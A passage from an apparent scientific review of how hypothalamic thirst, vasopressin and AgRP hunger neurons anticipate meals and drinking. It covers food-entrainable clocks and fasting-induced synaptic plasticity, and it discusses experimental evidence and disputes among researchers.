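In the 2016 experiments, mice that had fasted overnight received chow but no water. Their thirst neurons became more active as soon as they began to eat, and activity leveled off within 15 minutes. Their blood had not become more concentrated by then, but it had by 45 minutes. Zimmerman and colleagues concluded that signals from the mouth or gut activate the neurons before a meal affects the blood. Silencing the neurons greatly reduced how much mice drank with a meal. It did not reduce eating, and mice without water ate more when the neurons were silenced, so the thirst that comes with dry food seems to limit eating.

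Kim and colleagues dispute that the neurons anticipate anything in this case. They recorded from the subfornical organ's excitatory neurons in three mice and found no rise in activity in the first minute of eating. They argue that the later rise could be a response to more concentrated blood, because their laboratory had earlier found that blood concentration starts to climb within a minute or two of eating and is significantly higher after five minutes.

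The two groups disagree about how blood concentration changes during a meal, as well as about how the neurons respond. Both compared blood samples taken at only a few moments, so they could easily have missed a small early rise. Zimmerman's group showed that drugs blocking angiotensin did not prevent the response to eating, but this does not rule out a response to concentrated blood, which the neurons can detect without angiotensin. Measuring blood concentration and neural activity in the same animals during the same meal would help resolve the disagreement. The early response of thirst neurons to drinking is well established, but an early response to eating is less certain.

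### Rats that changed when they drank

Rats drink with their meals, and an experiment that Fitzsimons and Le Magnen reported in 1969 suggests that they can adjust this habit to their diet. The researchers switched rats from a high-carbohydrate diet to a high-protein one. The rats began to drink more, because the body turns surplus protein into urea and needs extra water to excrete it. At first they drank much of the extra water between meals, presumably when the need arose. Over the following days they shifted their drinking back to mealtimes, before the need arose.

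The delay suggests that the rats learned to drink more. If protein in the mouth or stomach triggered an inborn thirst, they should have drunk more with their first protein-rich meal. They seem to have learned that this food left them thirsty later, and to have started drinking with it in advance. This would resemble Booth's conditioned satiety, in which rats used a flavour's later effects to learn how much of it to eat.

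But the gut and liver also adjust to the extra protein over several days, so the rats might need water sooner after a meal than they did on the first day. They could then drink earlier without having learned anything about the food.

An experiment with two flavours could distinguish these explanations. Rats would eat a protein-rich food with one flavour and a carbohydrate-rich food with another on alternate days, so that their bodies adapted to the same mixture of both. Researchers would then test each flavour in foods that were otherwise identical. If the rats drank more with the flavour that had accompanied protein, they would have learned which food to prepare for. This would also show that the brain stores at least two values, which a general increase in thirst during meals would not require.

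Photometry could show whether thirst neurons take part in this learning. If the rise in their activity at the start of a protein-rich meal grew over several days, they would be receiving or storing a learned prediction. Zimmerman's mice had eaten chow all their lives, so their thirst neurons' response to it could be inborn, learned or both.

### Vasopressin neurons learn about the water bowl

Drinking also lowers vasopressin levels before the water dilutes the blood. As Kim and colleagues recount, physiologists found this in dehydrated dogs in the early 1980s, and other groups later saw it in people, monkeys, sheep and rats. This makes sense because the swallowed water will soon correct the shortage, so the kidneys no longer need to retain as much water.

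Blood samples could not show changes within seconds. In 2017 Mandelblat-Cerf and colleagues recorded directly from the vasopressin neurons in mice. Drinking lowered the neurons' activity within seconds, and so did cues that predicted water, according to the highlights in Neuroscience News' *Neurons Anticipate Body’s Response to Food and Water* (2016). Eating raised their activity within seconds, but cues that predicted food did not.

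Kim's group trained thirsty mice in daily sessions in which a water bowl appeared after a varying delay. Once the mice knew the routine, their vasopressin neurons became less active as soon as the bowl arrived. This response was absent at first and developed gradually over the training, which makes it clearer evidence of learning than anything yet found in thirst neurons.

The group traced the response to the median preoptic nucleus and organum vasculosum, which it treated as one region. Silencing both with a drug abolished the response to the bowl. Two types of neuron there connect directly to the vasopressin neurons, and they behave differently:

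- Excitatory neurons became less active when the bowl appeared, and less active still as the mouse drank. Silencing them weakened the vasopressin neurons' response to both the bowl and drinking, but about 30 per cent of the response to the bowl remained.
- Inhibitory neurons became more active when the bowl appeared, then returned to their earlier level within a minute. Silencing them removed the drop in vasopressin activity just before drinking, but had no effect on the drop during drinking.

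A learned cue for water therefore seems to reach vasopressin neurons mainly through a brief burst of inhibition, much as food cues reach AgRP neurons through the dorsomedial nucleus. The inhibitory neurons themselves responded to the bowl, so at least part of the learned change probably lies in them or further upstream, and it need not be in their synapses. Kim's group did not compare the synapses of trained and untrained mice. Possible sources of the signal include the dorsomedial nucleus and the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the brainstem.

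The response to eating depends on a different pathway. Silencing the median preoptic nucleus and organum vasculosum left the response intact, but silencing a larger area that included the arcuate nucleus weakened it. The cells responsible were neither AgRP nor POMC neurons, and nobody has identified them.

### Why thirst neurons might ignore the bowl

The recordings from the two kinds of neuron look like this:

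| Event | Thirst neurons of the subfornical organ | Vasopressin neurons |
|---|---|---|
| A learned cue for water | No response found | Activity falls, after several days of training |
| Drinking | Activity falls within a minute | Activity falls within seconds |
| Water in the stomach | Activity falls | Activity falls |
| Concentrated salt in the stomach | Activity rises | Activity rises |
| Eating | Activity rises, but the timing is disputed | Activity rises within seconds |

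Kim's group suspects that earlier experiments may have missed a response to learned cues in thirst neurons. The response might be small, or photometry might have hidden it by averaging cells that behave differently. They also point out that the vasopressin response takes days to develop, so other experiments may not have given the mice enough suitable training.

The 2019 imaging experiments give some support for this, since a few of the inhibitory neurons in the median preoptic nucleus responded when water became available, before the mice drank. The earlier test with a tone was also weak. It used only three mice, the tone lasted a third of a second, and water followed three seconds later, which left little time for a response to appear. But the mice had about a week of training, so too little time to learn is not an obvious explanation for the result.

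The absence of a response to a learned cue may also be useful to the animal. Yang, Wang and Oka (2021), in *Predicting changes in osmolality*, ask how a mouse could still want to drink if the sight of water had already quietened the neurons that make it thirsty. The lasting effect of neuropeptide Y prevents this problem for hunger neurons, but thirst neurons seem to have no equivalent. If a learned cue silenced thirst neurons completely, a thirsty mouse might lose interest in the water it had just found.

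Vasopressin neurons can respond to the bowl without this risk because they control the kidneys. Yang and colleagues suggest that separate cells in the lamina terminalis may regulate thirst and vasopressin. This is plausible but not yet proven. Many axons from the subfornical organ branch to several targets, and silencing the excitatory neurons of the median preoptic nucleus and organum vasculosum made mice drink less and also affected their vasopressin neurons.

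The learned response to the bowl makes the kidneys start adjusting a little earlier, but it does not seem to change the blood concentration that the body maintains. The experiment used only one cue, so it shows that mice can store a prediction about water but not how many separate predictions they can store.

### Drinking before sleep

A sleeping animal loses water through its breath and urine but does not drink. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which mice drank considerably more in the two hours before their main sleep period, which begins around dawn.

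Gizowski and colleagues reported this surge in 2016 and found that the mice had no immediate need for the extra water. When the researchers prevented the surge by restricting water during those hours, the mice became significantly dehydrated towards the end of the sleep period, so drinking early protects an animal from a shortage hours later.

The signal comes from the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus that acts as the brain's main daily clock. *Circadian Rhythms of the Hypothalamus* recounts that when two research groups destroyed this nucleus in rats in 1972, the animals lost their daily rhythm of drinking. They also lost their daily rhythm of movement, so the lesions could have affected drinking indirectly.

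Gizowski's group tested a path from the clock to thirst neurons in the organum vasculosum. Some clock neurons make vasopressin and release it onto these thirst neurons, where it acts as a transmitter rather than as a hormone that travels to the kidneys. The clock neurons became more active shortly before the sleep period. Using light to make them release vasopressin earlier in the night caused extra drinking, and blocking the release when drinking usually surges prevented the surge.

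This anticipation does not require individual learning. Animals could have evolved to drink before they sleep, because sleep has always interrupted drinking. A laboratory mouse with a bottle in its cage can drink whenever it wakes, so it has little chance to learn what happens if it goes to sleep without enough water.

Light adjusts the clock, so a mouse moved to a new light-dark schedule will eventually drink at a different hour. This lasting effect of experience only resets a clock the animal already had. It doesn't link drinking to any particular event, and a single value, the time of day, would be enough to store it.

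### A growing appetite for salt

An animal short of sodium needs salt as well as water. Repeated shortages can increase how much salt it consumes the next time, an effect physiologists call sensitization of sodium appetite.

Pereira-Derderian and colleagues produced the effect in 2016 by repeatedly withholding water from rats. A rat without water keeps losing sodium in its urine. If it then gets water but no salt, it can satisfy its thirst while still short of sodium, so researchers can measure its appetite for salt separately. Rats that had already been through this drank more salt solution than rats that had not. The researchers also found changes in gene activity in the hypothalamus, but these changes alone cannot show where the brain stores its record of past shortages.

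Sensitization differs from learning about a cue because the rats respond more strongly to the shortage itself, and no tone or flavour needs to predict it. A single number that rises with each episode could produce this result, as Byrnes suggests. Evidence for anything more elaborate would have to come from a different experiment, for example one in which rats took extra salt only in the cage where they had previously run short.

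Drinking more salt also does not mean the rats defend a higher level of sodium, because their kidneys can excrete the surplus. To test this, researchers would have to compare the level at which blood sodium settles in rats with and without a history of shortages when salt and water are freely available.

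## Hunger at the expected mealtime

Light sets the clock that makes mice drink before they sleep. Rats and mice can also anticipate meals, but they have to learn the mealtime from experience. *Standards of evidence in chronobiology* reports that when food comes at the same time every day, the animals start running about, pressing levers or searching the food bin one to three hours beforehand, usually within a week of the schedule starting. This behavior, called food-anticipatory activity, develops without any signal that food is coming, and even when the meal falls in the middle of the day, when these animals normally sleep.

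### How to tell a clock from a timer

A hungry animal might become restless simply because many hours have passed since it last ate. It might also have a timer that, like an hourglass, is reset by each meal and runs out shortly before the next. Or it might have an oscillator, a process that keeps cycling on its own. A regular event can bring an oscillator into step with it, which biologists call entrainment.

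| Observation | Hunger alone | Hourglass | Oscillator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation develops most readily when meals are about 22 to 31 hours apart | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |
| Without food, activity still peaks near the usual mealtime for two or more days | Not expected | Once at most | Expected |
| After a change of mealtime, activity moves to the new hour over several days | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |

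Missed meals provide the most informative evidence, because the animals' activity falls after the expected hour and rises again near the next mealtime, even though their hunger should keep growing. A timer that each meal has to restart, like an hourglass, should stop after a missed meal. Rats that earn food at fixed intervals of seconds or minutes do seem to use this kind of timer. Petersen, Cao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multiple entrained oscillator model of food anticipatory circadian rhythms* that these rats' anticipation lasts no more than one cycle once the food stops.

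Rats without a suprachiasmatic nucleus, which contains the brain's light-driven clock, still anticipate food given only at a set hour, and they continue to do so through several days without food. So another clock somewhere in the brain or body must time this anticipation. Researchers call it the food-entrainable oscillator, but they still don't know where it is.

### The dispute over the dorsomedial hypothalamus

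The clock that wakes an animal for meals is hard to find because almost every cell with a nucleus contains a molecular clock. *The metabolic significance of peripheral tissue clocks* (Hunter and Bechtold, 2025) describes a loop in which two proteins, CLOCK and BMAL1, switch on the genes for PER and CRY proteins, which build up and then switch CLOCK and BMAL1 off. The loop takes about 24 hours. Feeding mice only by day reverses this rhythm in the liver but not in the suprachiasmatic nucleus. It is therefore easy to find a tissue whose clock follows meals, but finding one does not show that its clock wakes the animal to eat.

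In 2006 two groups, led by Gooley and Mieda, reported that clock genes in the dorsomedial nucleus followed a daily rhythm in rats and mice that were anticipating a meal. Gooley's group also found that destroying the nucleus's cell bodies, while sparing the fibres passing through, weakened the anticipation. The same year, Landry and colleagues destroyed the whole area with radiofrequency current, and the animals still anticipated their meals. The review *Circadian adaptations to meal timing* describes later experiments that repeated both results.

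The review also describes well-fed rats that anticipated a tasty daily snack without developing a clock-gene rhythm in the dorsomedial nucleus. Other rats, given too little food at unpredictable hours, developed the rhythm but did not anticipate their meals. The review concludes that oscillators in this nucleus are neither necessary nor sufficient for anticipation.

One possible explanation for the effect of the toxin lesions is that dorsomedial cells inhibit the suprachiasmatic nucleus, which promotes rest by day in rats and mice. Losing those cells would make it harder for an animal to become active for a daytime meal, even if its food clock still kept time. *Evidence for Time-of-Day Dependent Effect of Neurotoxic Dorsomedial Hypothalamic Lesions*, a 2011 follow-up in rats, reported that the effect of such lesions depends on the hour of the meal, which fits this explanation. It is less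 clear why removing the whole area should do less harm than killing only its cell bodies.

Faber and colleagues (2021) used tetanus toxin to silence leptin-receptor neurons in the dorsomedial hypothalamus of seven mice (*Leptin receptor neurons in the dorsomedial hypothalamus regulate diurnal patterns of feeding*). When food was available for only ten hours a night, these mice did not adapt their behaviour to the schedule as controls did. This test differs from a short daytime meal because food was available for longer and during the animals' normal waking hours. Some cells with the same receptor also inhibit AgRP neurons directly, so silencing them could have changed the mice's appetite as well as their timing.

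### Are the known clock genes necessary?

Another argument for the dorsomedial nucleus came from a report that, in mice lacking the gene *Bmal1*, restoring it there was enough to bring back anticipation. *Standards of evidence in chronobiology* critiques that report, as part of a wider disagreement about whether the food clock uses the familiar molecular loop.

Hunter and Bechtold conclude that two clock genes matter for anticipating meals. Mice with a mutation in *Per2* and mice without *Rev-erbα* in the brain do not anticipate meals normally. Mice lacking other clock genes show relatively normal anticipation, which suggests that the food clock does not run on the standard clock-gene loop, because losing an essential part of that loop should stop it.

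The food clock may use a variant of the loop or some quite different chemistry. The results with *Per2* and *Rev-erbα* don't show which, because both genes also influence how the body senses and uses energy. A mouse without one of them might still keep time but lack the hunger or strength to act on it. Hunter and Bechtold note more generally that deleting a clock gene also removes the gene's other functions, so the effects of the deletion need not come from a broken clock.

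*Per2* is a plausible link between meals and circadian clocks. Carbohydrate in a meal causes the pancreas to release insulin, which raises levels of PER2 protein in tissues outside the brain but not in the suprachiasmatic nucleus. Energy shortage can also change a clock's speed. Doherty and Woodie (2026), in *Circadian Timekeeping Through Nutritional and Metabolic Sensory Networks*, describe an enzyme, active during fasting, that destabilises a CRY protein and lengthens the cycle.

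When Blum, Lamont and colleagues published *Isolating Neural Correlates of the Pacemaker for Food Anticipation* (2012), nobody knew whether the food clock was in one place or spread over a network, and this is still unknown. Hunter and Bechtold name the pathways for motivation and food seeking as the currently favoured sites, but these cover a large part of the brain.

### Hunger neurons on a feeding schedule

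AgRP neurons are a good candidate for driving hunger at the expected mealtime because they sense the body's energy needs and drive the search for food. Tan, Knight and Friedman (2014), in *Ablation of AgRP neurons impairs adaption to restricted feeding*, found that the neurons' activity changed rhythmically when mice could eat only at set hours. They then killed about half of the neurons in newborn mice. As adults, these mice ate and weighed as much as controls when food was always available, and they responded normally to leptin, ghrelin and fasting.

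On the feeding schedule, however, 30 per cent of them died within four days. The survivors were slow to regain weight and showed no anticipation after three days. Tan and his co-authors concluded that AgRP neurons are a key component of the food-entrainable oscillator.

The deaths show that mice need these neurons to cope with scarce food, but even a mouse that can tell the time can die on a restricted schedule because it cannot keep warm or eat fast enough. Three days is also early to judge anticipation, especially in mice that are losing weight. A stronger objection is that mice that lose AgRP neurons at birth fail to anticipate meals mainly during the day and can still anticipate them at night, as Podyma, Johnson and colleagues (2020) point out in *The p75 neurotrophin receptor in AgRP neurons is necessary for homeostatic feeding*. If AgRP neurons were an essential part of the clock, anticipation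 should fail at both times.

Podyma and colleagues found the same pattern after deleting the gene for p75NTR, a receptor that most AgRP neurons carry. The mice received food for three hours a day. Normal mice concentrated more and more of their daytime activity in the two hours before the meal, but mice without the receptor did not, even after five days. Both groups anticipated meals given at night. Deleting the receptor only from AgRP neurons also impaired anticipation of daytime meals.

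An overnight fast activated cells in the AgRP region about a third less in mice without the receptor than in normal mice. AgRP neurons may therefore drive a mouse to get up for food when its light-driven clock is promoting sleep. If so, the mouse would need these neurons to act on the food clock's timing by day, but they would not be the clock itself.

### Two accounts of the daily rhythm

Most photometry experiments last minutes, but hunger develops over hours. Nilufer Sayar-Atasoy, Deniz Atasoy and colleagues recorded AgRP neurons in mice for days at a time for a paper in *Nature Neuroscience*. Fadelli (2023) reports in *Study shows that AgRP neurons encode circadian feeding time in mice* that the neurons' activity rose and fell each day according to the animals' recent pattern of meals, not a gradual loss of energy. Atasoy proposed that past mealtimes set an unidentified clock, which raises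 the neurons' activity at those hours.

Douglass and colleagues (2025), in *Acute and circadian feedforward regulation of agouti-related peptide hunger neurons*, traced a daily rhythm in AgRP neuron activity to the light-driven clock instead. In mice with free access to food, this activity peaked around the time the animals began their main daily bout of eating. To test whether eating caused the rhythm, the researchers pumped food into the stomach at a constant rate day and night, and the rhythm persisted.

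The mealtime signal to AgRP neurons disappeared, along with the daily rhythm of eating, when researchers destroyed the suprachiasmatic nucleus. The signal reaches AgRP neurons through excitatory cells in the dorsomedial nucleus that make thyrotropin-releasing hormone (Trh). The dorsomedial nucleus therefore helps time meals, even if it does not contain the food clock. Littleton and colleagues describe a separate group of cells, in the arcuate nucleus, that also express the *Trh* gene but inhibit AgRP neurons.

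The two accounts are compatible if AgRP neurons receive timing signals from both clocks. The light-driven clock could set the rhythm when food is always available, and the food clock could shift it when food comes at an unusual hour. The lesion result doesn't exclude a food clock, because mice with free food and no suprachiasmatic nucleus eat at all hours and so have no regular mealtime to set one. A better test would be to destroy the nucleus, feed the mice at a fixed hour and record their AgRP neurons. If activity rose before each meal, and rose at the same hour on days without food, the signal would have to come from a clock set by meals.

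AgRP neurons may also keep time themselves. *Circadian Rhythms of the Hypothalamus* reports that arcuate tissue in a dish can maintain a daily rhythm of the PER2 protein for up to eight days. Cedernaes, Huang and colleagues (2019) found that the molecular clock inside AgRP neurons helps concentrate eating in waking hours. But the rhythm of clock genes in the arcuate nucleus disappears in mice that can eat only during the day, when they normally rest. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that these genes keep the time of a daytime meal.

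### What a clock stores

Entrainment to a meal can happen without the animal learning a new association between events, as can the resetting of the light-driven clock. Suppose a rat's food clock is set for a meal at noon, and the meal moves to 6 p.m. If each meal corrects a third of the remaining error, the clock will be off by four hours after one meal, 2.7 after two and 1.8 after three. The numbers are illustrative, but rats do shift their anticipation to a new mealtime in similar steps.

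A single clock that follows one daily meal is corrected with the same arithmetic as a prediction of calories, but it stores only one adjustable value, the hour at which it reaches a particular point in its cycle. To learn that ten tones each predict a different amount of food, an animal must store ten values and keep each one linked to its tone, which it cannot do by shifting one clock.

The distinction is less clear if an animal can also associate the time on its internal clock with food. Some birds and mammals learn to visit one feeding place in the morning and another in the afternoon, so they must link each place to a time of day. An animal doesn't need to make such links to anticipate one meal a day, but it might need them to anticipate several.

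### Three meals, four meals and a 26-hour day

Early experiments suggested that rats could anticipate two meals a day but not three. Petersen and colleagues suspected that the running wheels in those experiments had tired the rats too much. Instead of wheels, they gave seven rats levers that delivered food during three half-hour periods, eight hours apart. The levers stayed in the cage between meals, so a rat with no sense of time would have had to try them day and night. All seven rats pressed more before each of the three meals on at least some days. When food then stopped for 60 hours in constant darkness, they still pressed more at most of the mealtimes.

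When the seven rats were fed four meals a day, six hours apart, four of them anticipated every meal on many days, and the other three usually missed only the one early in the day. Six other rats, which had no suprachiasmatic nucleus, anticipated three meals about as well as the intact rats did.

A rat could anticipate three meals eight hours apart without storing three separate times. An oscillator with an eight-hour cycle would peak before every meal and need only one setting. Earlier experiments make this explanation less likely, because rats can also anticipate two meals at uneven intervals.

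Petersen's group gave seven rats one meal every 24 hours and another every 26. The second meal came two hours later each day, so it moved around the clock and past the first. On many days the rats anticipated both. During three days without food, all seven continued to press around the time of the 24-hour meal. All seven also pressed at least once when the 26-hour meal was due, and four did so for several cycles. The two rhythms repeated every 23.8 and 26.1 hours on average. Rats without a suprachiasmatic nucleus showed a similar pair of rhythms.

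To do this with one clock and a memory for the hour, a rat would have to learn that the second meal comes two hours later each day, then keep applying the rule without any meals to count from. Petersen and colleagues think it more likely that rats have many food oscillators, and they built a mathematical model to find out whether such a population could produce the behaviour. It contains 1,000 oscillators whose natural cycles vary in length around a day. The phase of an oscillator is its position in its cycle, and three things determine how fast it changes:

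change in phase = natural speed + weak pull from the other oscillators + pull from food

Food pulls the oscillators towards the same point in their cycles, and those already near that point at a mealtime synchronize with the meal most easily. With three meals, the oscillators form three groups. When one meal comes every 24 hours and another every 26, the oscillators group by the length of their natural cycles. An oscillator with a natural cycle of 25.5 hours, for example, has to shorten it by an hour and a half to follow the 24-hour meal but lengthen it by only half an hour to follow the 26-hour meal. When the simulated meals stop, the oscillators in each group gradually drift apart, so the peaks of activity become wider and lower.

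The model reproduced the rats' main patterns, although it predicted slightly too much activity between meals when there were four a day. It leaves out hunger and the light-driven clock. The simulation shows that rats could time several meals without learning a separate rule for each, but it cannot show that the brain contains such a population of oscillators. The memory would consist of the point each oscillator had reached in its cycle, so no synapse would need to change, and comparing synapses in brain slices could miss it.

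The 24-hour and 26-hour experiment also shows that the system stores more than one value, since the rats' timing shifted every day for one meal but stayed the same for the other. Byrnes's simplest examples store only one number, such as a count of victories or salt shortages. A larger population of oscillators might also track more mealtimes, so the system partly passes his test of whether a bigger version would work better.

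The oscillators can store only the times of meals, not what a new smell or sound predicts. Like the aligned maps of the superior colliculus, they have several adjustable values that all serve one inborn purpose. The experiments do not suggest that a feeding schedule changes the body weight an animal defends, but none was designed to test this. They also do not show that the hypothalamus stores the mealtimes. Rats can anticipate meals without the suprachiasmatic or dorsomedial nucleus, and the oscillators could be almost anywhere else.

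## How fasting changes the synapses of hunger neurons

Food cues, calories in the gut and daily clocks change the signals that reach AgRP neurons, and fasting also changes the synapses that receive them. After a day without food, a mouse's AgRP neurons receive more excitatory input, and part of the increase lasts until the animal regains the weight it lost. These changes depend on a receptor that also helps form memories in the hippocampus, so they look like learning inside the hunger circuit.

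### Leptin and the balance of synapses

How often a neuron fires depends partly on the balance between its excitatory and inhibitory synapses. In *Rapid rewiring of arcuate nucleus feeding circuits by leptin*, Pinto, Roseberry and colleagues (2004) bred mice whose AgRP and POMC neurons carried different fluorescent proteins, to tell the two kinds of cell apart. They compared normal mice with *ob/ob* mice, which cannot make leptin and become very obese. In the *ob/ob* mice, the balance favoured excitation of AgRP neurons and inhibition of POMC neurons. A starving animal also has little leptin, so one would expect the same balance there.

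Giving *ob/ob* mice leptin shifted the synapses towards the normal pattern within hours. According to the review *The Leptin Receptor Complex*, this happened before the mice ate less or lost weight, so neither change can have caused it. The shift in the synapses may be one reason the mice then ate less. But leptin also changes the firing of these neurons directly, so the timing doesn't show how much the synapses contributed.

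Leptin also helps to wire these circuits in infancy, so a mouse that has never had the hormone is an unusual animal in which to study adult synapses. The review *Plasticity of the Melanocortin System* points out that other early evidence came from animals without ovaries or adrenal glands. Researchers found only in the early 2010s that the same synapses change in normal animals when they go without food.

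### A loop that keeps excitation high

In *Hunger states switch a flip-flop memory circuit*, Yang, Atasoy and colleagues (2011) recorded the excitatory currents arriving at AgRP neurons in brain slices. Food deprivation and ghrelin both increased these currents, and the increase from ghrelin persisted for hours after the researchers removed the hormone.

They traced this persistence to the axon terminals that release glutamate onto AgRP neurons. The review *Recent Insights into the Role of Hypothalamic AMPK Signaling Cascade* sets out the steps:

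1. Ghrelin causes the terminal to release calcium from its internal stores.
2. The calcium activates an enzyme called CaMKKβ, which activates another enzyme, AMPK.
3. AMPK causes channels called ryanodine receptors to release more calcium from the stores.
4. This calcium activates more CaMKKβ, so AMPK stays active and the terminal keeps releasing extra glutamate, even without ghrelin.

Leptin ends the cycle indirectly. It activates POMC neurons, which release an opioid, probably beta-endorphin, and the opioid shuts the loop down.

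An invented example shows why a loop like this has only two resting states. Suppose the calcium in a terminal can range from 0 to 100. Above 50, the loop drives it up to 100, and below 50, the terminal clears half of it every minute. A pulse of ghrelin that adds 60 units to a quiet terminal therefore sends the calcium to 100, where it stays. A pulse that adds only 40 has no lasting effect, because the calcium falls to 20, then 10, then 5. If an opioid later lowers the calcium in an active terminal from 100 to 30, it drains away the same way, and the terminal stays quiet until the next large pulse of ghrelin.

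The hunger circuit has two stable states, so it can store one bit, like the electronic circuit called a flip-flop. The bit records which signal last crossed its threshold, ghrelin or the opioid that leptin triggers. It doesn't record how far ghrelin rose above its threshold or what the mouse saw or smelled at the time.

Each AgRP neuron has many excitatory terminals, so in principle they could store many bits. But a hormone in the blood reaches all of them at once. If their thresholds differed, a larger rise in ghrelin would switch on more terminals, but the proportion switched on would still record only a single value, the size of the rise.

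The memory would be most useful when ghrelin and leptin give opposite signals. During a long fast, ghrelin is high anyway and can keep the terminals on without any memory. If a starved mouse then eats a small meal, its ghrelin may fall while its fat stores and leptin are still low, and terminals that stayed on would keep it hungry. This is an inference from the slice experiments, which do not show how long a terminal stays on in a living mouse. According to the AMPK review, AMPK also lacks this self-sustaining property in some types of cell.

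Chen and colleagues found that stimulating AgRP neurons causes hunger that outlasts the neurons' firing, an effect that later work traced to neuropeptide Y. The loop that Yang's group described produces a different kind of persistence, by acting on the input to those neurons. It could coexist with the rapid drop in AgRP activity at the sight of food, because inhibition from the dorsomedial nucleus can quieten an AgRP neuron while the excitatory terminals that contact it remain switched on.

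### New spines on hunger neurons

The AgRP neurons themselves also change. Liu, Kong and colleagues studied the NMDA receptor, which responds to glutamate, in *Fasting activation of AgRP neurons requires NMDA receptors* (2012). The receptor lets calcium into a neuron only if glutamate arrives while the neuron is already active. In the hippocampus, this calcium strengthens the synapse, so the receptor can link two things that happen at the same time. Bradford Lowell, who led the work, made a comparison with memory in the Harvard Gazette's *exploring roots of hunger eating behaviors* (2012).

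Mice bred to lack NMDA receptors on their AgRP neurons ate much less and were much thinner than controls, while mice bred to lack them on their POMC neurons ate normally.

In normal mice, a 24-hour fast increased the number of dendritic spines on AgRP neurons. Spines are tiny knobs on a neuron's branches, and each usually receives one excitatory synapse. The neurons also received more excitatory input and fired faster. In mice whose AgRP neurons lacked NMDA receptors, fasting no longer strengthened this input. These mice were also thin, but that is weaker evidence that the strengthening matters, because NMDA receptors also carry some of the ordinary excitatory current. Losing that current could reduce hunger even if no synapse changed.

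In *A Postsynaptic AMPK/p21-Activated Kinase Pathway Drives Fasting-Induced Synaptic Plasticity in AgRP Neurons*, Kong, Dagon and colleagues (2016) found that a day's fast more than doubled the activity of the enzyme AMPK inside AgRP neurons. They then used a virus to give some AgRP neurons a permanently active form of AMPK, and compared these cells with unaltered AgRP neurons in the same well-fed mice. The altered cells had more spines, received more frequent excitatory currents and fired faster, as they do after a fast. When the group altered the neurons on both sides of the brain, the mice ate more and gained fat.

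With a disabled form of AMPK, fasting no longer added spines to the neurons or made them fire faster, and the mice ate less after a fast.

AMPK acts on another enzyme, p21-activated kinase (PAK), which was already known to build spines elsewhere in the brain. Blocking PAK in fasted mice left AgRP neurons with fewer spines and weaker input, though the control neurons came from a different strain of mice that had received no virus. In a better-controlled comparison between the two sides of the same brain, active AMPK increased the input to AgRP neurons on one side but not on the other, where the researchers had also blocked PAK.

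Kong and colleagues suggest that ghrelin, NMDA receptors and the neuron's own firing all raise calcium, and that the calcium activates AMPK. They did not test this whole sequence. AMPK is best known for responding to a cell's own energy supply, but they think it unlikely that a lack of fuel within the neuron activates it here.

### Which side of the synapse changes

Yang and colleagues (2011) located AMPK in the terminals that release glutamate onto AgRP neurons, whereas Kong and colleagues (2016) located it in the AgRP neurons themselves.

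In Kong's electrical recordings, fasting made the smallest excitatory currents more frequent but no larger. Either new synapses or more frequent glutamate release from existing ones could explain this. The added dendritic spines are better evidence for new synapses, because a change confined to the axon terminal would not obviously add spines.

The experiments also differed, as Yang's group mostly studied ghrelin and applied drugs to slices, whereas Kong's studied fasting and altered genes in living mice before cutting the slices. Kong and colleagues accept that AMPK could act in the terminals as well. Disabling AMPK only in the cells that send axons to AgRP neurons would test this, but researchers first need to identify those cells.

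### An amplifier that lasts until the weight returns

In *A synaptic amplifier of hunger for regaining body weight in the hypothalamus*, Grzelka, Wilhelms and colleagues (2023) identified one such group in the paraventricular nucleus. These neurons make thyrotropin-releasing hormone (TRH) and excite AgRP neurons directly. They are separate from the TRH cells in the dorsomedial nucleus that time daily meals.

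Fasting doubled the frequency of excitatory currents at this connection, according to The Medical Republic's *The neurons that doom your diet to failure*. Neuroscience News' *Synaptic Plasticity May Affect Diet Outcomes* attributes the increase to a larger number of active synapses. The increase lasted until the mice regained the weight they had lost.

The researchers then used a drug to silence the TRH neurons in fasting mice, and the connection did not strengthen. When food returned, these mice ate much less than controls over the first 8 and 24 hours and regained less weight over the following days. They may have eaten less at first as a direct effect of silencing, if some of the drug was still active when the food came back. The slower weight regain is harder to explain that way and suggests that the strengthened synapses matter.

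Henning Fenselau, who led the research, hopes that blocking the change could help people keep weight off after a diet. All the evidence so far comes from mice, and a drug would have to weaken one connection without making people lose interest in food altogether.

The strengthening of these synapses seems to defend the weight a mouse had before fasting, because it ends once the mouse regains that weight. Fasting therefore changes how strongly the hunger circuit acts, not the weight it defends. Another of Grzelka's results fits this account less well. Briefly stimulating the TRH pathway in mice that had no need for food strengthened the synapses for a long time and caused a lasting weight gain that depended on NMDA receptors.

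By contrast, the mice that gained weight when Krashes and colleagues stimulated their AgRP neurons directly soon lost it after the injections stopped. A lasting change in the input to AgRP neurons may therefore have an effect that a temporary rise in their activity does not. It is still unclear whether that lasting change alters the defended weight, because a mouse can stay heavy simply by being hungrier than usual. Researchers could test this by putting the heavier mice on a diet, then giving them free access to food and seeing whether they return to the new weight or the old one.

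### Weaker inputs to POMC neurons

Active AgRP neurons also leave lasting changes in the cells they connect to. In 2021 researchers recorded from pairs of neurons, one AgRP and one POMC, in slices of the arcuate nucleus. They made the AgRP neuron fire about once every three seconds for ten minutes, then measured the POMC neuron's excitatory currents for the next hour. In connected pairs from well-fed mice, the currents fell to 74 per cent of their earlier size and stayed low, while in unconnected pairs they did not change.

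AgRP neurons do not release glutamate, so the synapses that weakened must have belonged to other cells. The AgRP neuron had made its neighbour less responsive to excitation from elsewhere. Fasting increased this effect, and the researchers used drugs to find out which messengers were responsible:

| Mouse | Drug added to the slice | POMC neuron's excitatory currents after AgRP firing |
|---|---|---|
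| Fed | None | 74% |
| Fasted for 24 hours | None | 47% |
| Fasted | Blocked neuropeptide Y receptors | 71% |
| Fasted | Countered agouti-related protein | 66% |
| Fasted | Countered both, and one type of GABA receptor | 87% |

Soaking slices from fasted mice in leptin or insulin for an hour also reduced the effect. Hunger thus strengthens the inputs to the neurons that drive eating and weakens the inputs to neurons that restrain it. These experiments used only about six pairs of cells per group, but other cells show a similar pattern:

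- *Fasting inhibits excitatory synaptic input on paraventricular oxytocin neurons* found that a 24-hour fast weakened the input to oxytocin neurons, which restrain eating, and that this lasted for three days after food returned. The animals also overate for those three days. Blocking one type of neuropeptide Y receptor in the paraventricular nucleus during the fast prevented both effects.
- Orexin neurons in the lateral hypothalamus gain excitatory synapses during a fast, until these outnumber inhibitory ones by ten to one on the cell body. The review *Daily Fluctuation of Orexin Neuron Activity and Wiring* reports that eating again partly reverses the change and that leptin prevents it.

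### A record of hunger or a memory of events

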